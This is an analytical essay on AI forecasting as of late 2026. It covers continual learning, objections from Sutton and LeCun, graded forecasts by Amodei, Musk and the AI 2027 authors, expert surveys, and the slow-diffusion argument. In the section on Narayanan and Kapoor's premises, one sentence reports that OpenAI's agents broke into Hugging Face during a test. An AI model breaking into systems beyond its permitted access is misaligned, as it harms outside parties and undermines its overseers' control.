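Results from the leading commercial models are harder to interpret. Mertens and colleagues found steady improvement across thousands of text-based tasks. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would buying training data for every field at once, and Patel shows that AI companies buy a lot. Data suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. AI companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from transfer.

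Models still lag on tasks that need judgement. METR found this when it asked them to design AI evaluations, though Anthropic's tests of research judgement showed improvement. In a 2026 talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy described this unevenness, saying that a model can be superb at code and still give foolish advice on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

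Amodei told Patel that he could be wrong if AI came to do everything verifiable and a good part of the rest, but never all of it. Patel doubted that such an AI could replace a software engineer, whose job includes explaining what to build and why. Amodei replied that writing memos about a grand vision is the company's job, not the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. Such an AI could still be worth a great deal of money, but it would not meet a definition that includes writing extremely good novels.

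### Patel's video editor

Patel thinks AI's larger weakness is its inability to learn on the job. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to help produce his show. The tools rewrote transcripts, picked clips and helped him draft essays. These are short text tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that he had no good way to improve the tools. He could rewrite the instructions, but this produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his human editors.

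He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at its mid-2025 level, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when a model would have the skill that a human video editor has after six months on the job. An editor spends those months learning what the audience likes, what Patel likes and how to weigh one against the other.

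Amodei expected a country of geniuses to be able to do this, but not necessarily by learning the way the editor does. Broad training already gives a model more knowledge than any employee has. It can also learn within its context, the text and other material available to it during a session. For the editing job, it could watch Patel's earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of edits and question his staff. Amodei said a million tokens of context can be equivalent to days of human learning.

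Amodei's main example was programming. Engineers at Anthropic seldom complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the codebase and take in what a new employee might need six months to learn. He thought that broad training and learning in context might together be enough for powerful AI, though he was not certain.

Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete external memory, which most jobs do not have.

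### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Amodei's reply applies better to an editor's work than Patel's answer suggests. Raw footage and finished episodes together record thousands of editing choices. By comparing them, a model could infer preferences that Patel had never put into words, since language models are good at learning patterns from examples.

But some knowledge is never recorded. The files do not show why Patel rejected a cut or how he would react to one that nobody has tried. A salesperson gradually learns which customers say "maybe" when they mean "no", and a hospital manager learns whom to call before a difficult meeting. People learn these things by trying something, seeing how others react and adjusting. An AI could do the same, but it would have to keep what it learned.

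Models can already learn from feedback within a session. Patel found that when he replaced a model's bad paragraph with his own and told it why, its next suggestions could be good, but by the end of the session it had lost this understanding. This happens even in programming, because the code doesn't contain everything important. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, compresses long sessions into summaries, and in Patel's experience it often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

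Some of Patel's troubles have simpler fixes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that far more work on the tools was possible (thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that ordinary fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, with a little RL would probably solve the podcasting tasks Patel described. They may well be right about the podcast, but an AI that needs someone to set up a training run for every new job is still much less convenient than a person who learns by doing the work.

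Current benchmarks provide little evidence about who is right. A project on the Remote Labor Index comes with a written brief and ends on delivery, so an AI that improved over six months with one client would score no better than one that did not. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes some stranger experiments in which AI systems run a simulated vending machine, organise live events or manage a real café and shop. He lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

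### How much a long context can hold

Learning in context can replace six months of experience only if that experience fits in the model's context window. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, so an editor would take in two million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. That is only a few times the million tokens Amodei mentioned, although video would add much more.

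Using so much text well may be harder than storing it. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it, so the model could not just search for a matching phrase. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. But an editor has to make similar connections, such as linking a remark made in March about pacing to a scene in August that nobody describes as slow.

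Amodei called long context an engineering problem. A model trained on short texts may do badly on long ones, so developers have to train it on long ones. They also need enough memory for the numbers the model stores about every token it has read. Patel was less confident, because context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023, but much more slowly since.

### Changing the model as it works

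The other approach is continual learning in the strict sense, in which the model's weights change with experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting: training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this by letting some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that new knowledge does not immediately overwrite the old. They tested the idea on models far smaller than commercial ones.

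Another obstacle is that feedback at work is rare. An editor may get a few comments a day, while RL often uses hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. Greenblatt suspects that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from RL. In his view, AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but is improving at both. If he is right, learning on the job is closely connected to judging one's own work, because a model that cannot tell whether its work was good has little to learn from.

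Forecasts for continual learning differ by years. Patel gave even odds that, by 2032, an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects automated AI research to speed up the search for a method. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within one to two years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a solution in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). In June, Patel still described learning from little data as a problem that the laboratories hoped automated researchers would solve.

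If AI could learn on the job, this ability would matter more than it does for any single employee, because copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. He is therefore sceptical about the next few years but expects enormous change after them. He also predicts that a poor early version will appear first, so the lack of a finished one in 2026 does not count against his date. The year's results in mathematics and code do not count against it either, because a model can solve a problem well without retaining anything from the last one.

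### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, doubts that language models are the right starting point. Patel interviewed him in September 2025 and later put a version of his argument to Amodei. Patel's version was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. On this view, a better design would learn continually from experience and make today's separate training phase obsolete.

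According to Patel's essay of June 2026, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The difference is 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens and reaches Patel's "close to a million fold" only near the top of that range.

Amodei accepts the puzzle but guesses that it does not matter. People start with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts from random weights, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. Patel replies that the genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to contain anything like the terabytes of weights in a frontier model. Even a trained model needs a huge amount of data for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors to teach them.

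Larger models learn more from each token, but probably not enough to close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, describes a model's prediction error as

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is an error that nothing removes. With DeepMind's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model that uses its compute as well as possible has a middle term 0.82 times the size of the last one. An infinitely large network would eliminate the middle term. The last term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A 50,000-fold gap would still be almost 6,000-fold. This stretches the formula far beyond the models that DeepMind tested, but it supports Sutton's view that people learn in a different way.

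However, inefficient learning doesn't have to stop AI from becoming very capable. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be very wasteful and still be profitable. Patel expects this to work for common tasks but not for jobs that bring new kinds of problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

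Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also treats the laboratories' behaviour as evidence, arguing that training skill by skill on verifiable outcomes would make little sense if they were close to a system that learns like a person. Amodei answers that this training is meant to produce generalisation, not to cover every skill. There is also a commercial explanation, since a company that expects a better method in two years can still profit now from models that are better at spreadsheets.

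If Sutton is right, each new field will keep requiring large amounts of data, and a different kind of learner will eventually replace language models. AI's solutions to open problems in 2026 are evidence that such models can do more than repeat what people had already worked out. But nobody has shown a leading model learning a new profession from as little experience as a person needs, so these results do not count against the claim about efficiency.

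### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, makes the broadest claim. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence". He thinks an intelligent system needs to predict the results of its actions using an internal model of how the physical world behaves, learned largely from video and other sensory data.

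In talks since 2023, he has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error that the answer cannot recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1%, this probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

The results of 2026 are strong evidence against this second argument. Agents that work on software for days write millions of tokens, and they would fail if they could not recover from mistakes. They recover by running the code, seeing it fail and fixing it. The argument may still apply where nothing reveals a mistake, as in a long strategic plan. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to judge. Fable 5.2's work with robots is some evidence against it, but solving a puzzle cube is very different from working in an unfamiliar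 kitchen.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that AI agents did not work and that fixing them would take about a decade. He said they were not intelligent enough, were poor at using computers and at handling anything besides text, and could not learn continually (Fortune, 2025). By an agent he meant something "like an employee or an intern" (quoted on Willison's weblog), a stricter standard than many people use. He based the estimate of a decade on intuition and fifteen years of watching predictions, according to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

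Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about programming within weeks. In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December he left about 80% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He thought the models had crossed a threshold of coherence in December. They still made assumptions without checking them, rarely asked for clarification and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. By February 2026 an agent could finish in 30 minutes a project that had recently taken a weekend, but he thought it still needed a person's judgement and taste, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports.

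Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026)). His statements since then come from someone with a stake in the company, but he reversed his view on programming months earlier.

His forecast of a decade was wrong almost at once for programming agents. It remains open for an AI that could join a firm and learn its work, because continual learning was on his list and nobody has shown it at a human level. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported that he believed a very small group could now do years of technical work in weeks, while most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift".

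## How earlier forecasts turned out and what independent forecasters expect

Karpathy's ten-year forecast is one of many AI predictions with a date attached, and enough of those dates have passed to check how the predictions turned out. Amodei has predicted models' abilities fairly well, although he missed his shortest deadline by a wide margin. Elon Musk's predictions have been poor. Most forecasters outside the AI companies expect human-level AI much later than Amodei does, but they have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, so their dates need correcting too.

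### The leaders' record

Amodei's 2023 forecasts come from Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Many of the later forecasts come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise in grading AI forecasts. The table also includes one from Altman's essay *Reflections* (January 2025) and one that Amodei gave to Axios in May 2025.

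| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | After an hour's talk, AI seems "basically like a generally well educated human", in "two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Right, in Patel's judgement |
| Amodei, summer 2023 | AI could enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years; "could be 50-50" | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unclear; companies have raised their own risk ratings |
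| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly right for programming, otherwise wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Late, even at Anthropic |
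| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not reached |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not reached |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Right, and too cautious |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; not reached after one year |
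| Altman, 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |

Amodei's most successful forecast was about an hour's conversation with an AI. He chose this threshold when Patel asked him when AI would be roughly at human level. In February 2026 Patel told him he had been right, but this is one well-informed user's judgement, as nobody ran a formal test.

Patel also said he felt unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. But in 2023, three years before the present argument about adoption, Amodei had said that a model could pass this threshold without being able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He explained that a laboratory gains little from a system that beats the average person at everything, because it needs one that can speed up its thousand best experts. He added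 that companies lose time fitting a chatbot into their work, through "mysterious frictions" that simple economic models leave out.

The warning about biological attacks is harder to judge. Amodei based it on six months of work with specialists, who found that models could sometimes supply steps missing from textbooks but still made things up. OpenAI has since raised its rating of its models' biological risk to "High", and Anthropic has adopted stricter safeguards. These decisions suggest that he was right that the risk would grow, but they do not establish that a model could guide someone through a large-scale attack. Amodei gave even odds, so neither outcome would show his forecast to be far wrong.

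### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his forecast about code at a public event in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported it as covering "all the code produced", and a photo caption left out the word "may" from his twelve-month remark. He has since defended a narrower version that covers Anthropic and some of its customers.

The narrower version came true late, if at all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025, a little over seven months after the forecast. Relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood estimated that AI was writing about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted.

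Amodei's own accounts varied. In September 2025 he said "70, 80, 90%". In October he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, though not uniformly. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had "happened at Anthropic". Yet in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic put the share of merged code at "more than 80%". The company would probably have said "more than 90%" if it could. If so, the forecast had still not come true after more than twice its outer limit of six months, even at the company where it was most likely to.

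Redwood also scored the forecast, reading "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of a miss. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster scores one bit more than a rival by giving twice the probability to what happens. Redwood's author had expected a miss and estimated a gain of a little over one bit over Amodei, which corresponds to giving a miss a probability of just over 70%. That is a modest penalty for one forecast, and Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to say plainly that he had been wrong.

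Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder to the forecast. The blogger had expected to laugh at it on its anniversary, but by then he thought AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, though he offered no data. He also thought the forecast too facile. Taylor, who marked it "false in the relevant sense", rejects the number of lines as a measure altogether.

### Mathematics on time, office work late

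The other forecasts were more accurate about mathematics than about jobs in general. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year. Models were solving open problems in 2026, so he was only slightly early, if at all. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said in 2025 that by 2026 AI would probably do any job that can be done remotely on a computer better, faster and cheaper than a person. But in November 2026 the best model matched professionals on 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

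Whether some forecasts came true depends on how one reads them. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In February METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so by that measure his prediction came true months early. But it was wrong if models must succeed 80% of the time, because the best published time horizon at that success rate was about three hours that spring.

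Taylor found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. She warns of a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Her own forecast for 2025 underestimated AI, as she had doubted that models would solve a certain kind of word puzzle, and reasoning models did.

### AI 2027 and its predecessor

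The scenario *AI 2027* allows a more systematic test because it contains many numbers with dates. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published it in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, their rough median for a superhuman coder was 2028.

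*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Averaged over categories of prediction, the pace was about 0.65. The group averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, would not dominate the result. The average over individual predictions was 0.75. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the one that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users.

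The average conceals large differences:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, whereas the scenario had 85%.
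- AI sped up research much less than expected. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed most of this gap to a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

The SWE-bench result probably makes the scenario look less accurate than it was. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%, so the scenario's 85% was nearly unreachable for a model that had not seen the expected answers in training.

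If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become about 50, which would move superintelligence to mid-2029. The group's own adjusted range for the whole transition is mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. A later estimate puts the pace at 70 to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) reports that the forecasters' timelines had shortened slightly, after lengthening over 2025.

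A central trajectory at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The horizon measured in spring was about three hours. If it doubled every four months, it would be around 15 hours by December, which is three doublings, or a year, behind that trajectory. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which gives its leading company annualised revenue of $55 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion.

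Amodei's dates for a country of geniuses might also be too early. In February 2026 he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive within one to three years. Multiplying those times by 1.5, as the AI 2027 grading suggests, gives August 2027 to August 2030. Doubling them, as the forecast about code suggests, gives early 2028 to early 2032. But two cases are weak evidence for a correction, and the forecast about conversation needed none.

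Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges that nearly all of it came true, though he co-wrote the later scenario and so is a friendly judge. Two of the misses he lists were events that happened earlier than predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

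Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the same record in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the predictions about social effects were, overall, not even right about the direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They argue that social effects arise from how people use a technology and cannot be predicted from its abilities. For example, the public expected AI to manipulate elections, but few people expected users to form attachments to chatbots. If they are right, a good record of predicting benchmarks gives little reason to trust a forecaster on jobs or growth. That is a reason to judge Amodei's forecast about office jobs separately from his forecast of powerful AI.

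Narayanan and Kapoor make few dated predictions. When asked about 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. But they have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interest, so the prediction has not strictly failed.

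### Experts who guessed too low

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on many kinds of questions. Both groups failed to predict one of the clearest milestones of 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

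A newer panel also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked how long an 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the level the panel expected eight months later.

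The panel's longer forecast on the same measure looks just as slow. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or five and a half to ten months if each doubling takes four to seven months. Progress on METR's tasks would have to slow abruptly for the experts' date to be right.

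People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who answered a survey around the start of 2025:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
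| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and even tripling it, the fastest growth many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion.

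Respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who gave earlier dates, so such scores do little to settle who is right about the longer term. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree more about what high scores mean for real work than about what next year's scores will be.

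### The same question with different definitions

Independent forecasts range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they concern different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) presents the results of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project, conducted in late 2023. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, updates its median forecasts continuously, and the table gives them as of July 2026.

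| Forecaster | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes set tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests, among them a long adversarial conversation and assembling a model car by robot | October 2032 |
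| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

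The August update defines "full automation of coding" as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A system could meet that test and still be useless at law or biology.

The institute's definition is closer to Amodei's "powerful AI". The system must be on sale, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The question is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Amodei's system has to be more skilled, surpassing the best people, but it doesn't have to be on sale or stay under a maximum price.

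The institute's headline date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Combining these forecasts gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. Amodei gives a more capable system about a 90% chance by 2035.

Comparing the same people's answers to different questions shows how much definitions affect forecasts. On Metaculus, the forecast date is four years later under the demanding definition than under the weak one. In a 2025 forecast that Taylor quotes, Lifland put an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034, a spread of three years. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are 69 years apart, although a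 machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Much of that gap must come from the wording, so it is hard to rely on either date.

Forecasters disagree about more than definitions. Lifland expects superintelligence, the most demanding event, more than a decade before the institute's experts expect AI that beats most professionals. Among people who have thought carefully about definitions, differences in definition account for three or four years, but the gap between these two forecasts is about twenty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that even on identical questions, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about.

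On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, well above the roughly 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039. They seem to think either that AI can transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI, or that the panel would be slow to agree that AI had met it. Experts and superforecasters have both raised their estimates of AI's importance since mid-2025, superforecasters by about twice as much.

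### What insiders know and what they gain

Laboratory leaders see models before release, which can give them a large advantage in judging AI progress. For example, OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 came from an unreleased model, so an outside expert who judged AI by the products on sale that month was relying on older evidence.

This advantage probably shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a model's average prediction error follows a very regular curve, sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when particular abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, will arrive. He likened the first to forecasting average weather and the second to forecasting the weather on a particular day. Powerful AI is a set of such abilities. His forecast about code should have been much easier, since it covered only the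 next two quarters and concerned his own staff's use of a tool his company made, but he still got the timing wrong.

Amodei also has reasons to sound confident. Redwood Research points out that he benefits if people think his predictions came true and that AI is advancing fast. It trusts precise statements in Anthropic's official safety reports, which more people check, but not his offhand remarks. In 2025 it worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit that its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was wrong, instead of revising it during 2026. Amodei partly justified that worry in January 2026, when he shifted his dates without acknowledging the change.

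Self-interest does not fully explain the laboratory leaders' forecasts. Anthropic's plans for managing dangerous AI depend on people trusting what it reports about its models, so exaggeration would undermine them. OpenAI had as much reason to exaggerate as anyone, and its forecast of "very small discoveries" for 2026 turned out too modest. People other than laboratory leaders also give early dates, including Kokotajlo and half of the 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey. But AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own monthly newsletter, so they were not a neutral sample.

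Laboratory leaders can sincerely agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Amodei said at the event where he made the forecast about code (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series*) that the sceptical public might be right and that he might be "high on my own supply". Someone who thought powerful AI was forty years away would have been unlikely to found or join a company to build it, so the leaders' agreement partly reflects who chose the job. They would agree about as much even if they were wrong about the date.

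## Why technologies spread slowly, and whether AI will too

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will take decades, even a correct forecast of when powerful AI will exist is a poor guide to when it will change the economy. Factories needed about forty years to make good use of electricity, which supports their claim of a long delay. But the delay has become shorter with each major technology, and AI could remove some of the causes of delay, so ten to twenty years is at least as plausible for AI as forty.

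### The argument and its premises

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they call their view a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prediction rests on four premises:

1. AI helps or harms people when they use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Development leads to widespread use only through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and something limits the speed of each.
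3. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, in habits, firms, laws and the need for real-world experience, so a better model does not remove them.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies, those used across most of the economy, took decades to pass through these stages, and AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold.

The premise about use has at least one exception. AI can do harm outside the laboratory before any customer has it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The economic benefits still depend on use, though. Most of the dispute is about whether better AI can remove the outside limits and whether AI resembles electricity.

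The table applies the stages to programming. It follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, from a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same methods |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
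| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Changes in organisations, laws and norms |

The stages also depend on each other, because developers often need experience from real use before they can improve a technology. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because their developers had to repeatedly put cars on the road, collect data and improve the software. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman notes that the argument holds only if many other fields are more like driving than chess. That seems likely for work that depends on trade secrets or unwritten knowledge.

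Turning a model into a product takes time partly because capable models can be unreliable. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a firm can hand those over without checking the results. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that benchmarks don't distinguish between these cases. His team measured reliability separately, for example by changing the task slightly or testing whether the agent could detect its own failures. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

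Adoption can lag even when a product is free and easy to access. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. But use rose steeply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows that changing a product can quickly remove a barrier to adoption.

Diffusion is the slowest stage because many people must change together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows that failing to modernise is expensive. No airline or airport can replace the system alone.

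### A view that does not depend on AI stalling

None of this requires AI to stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, and replied that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 are therefore no evidence against them. But they also cannot cite AI's weaknesses as support, and only evidence about how people use AI can show whether they are right.

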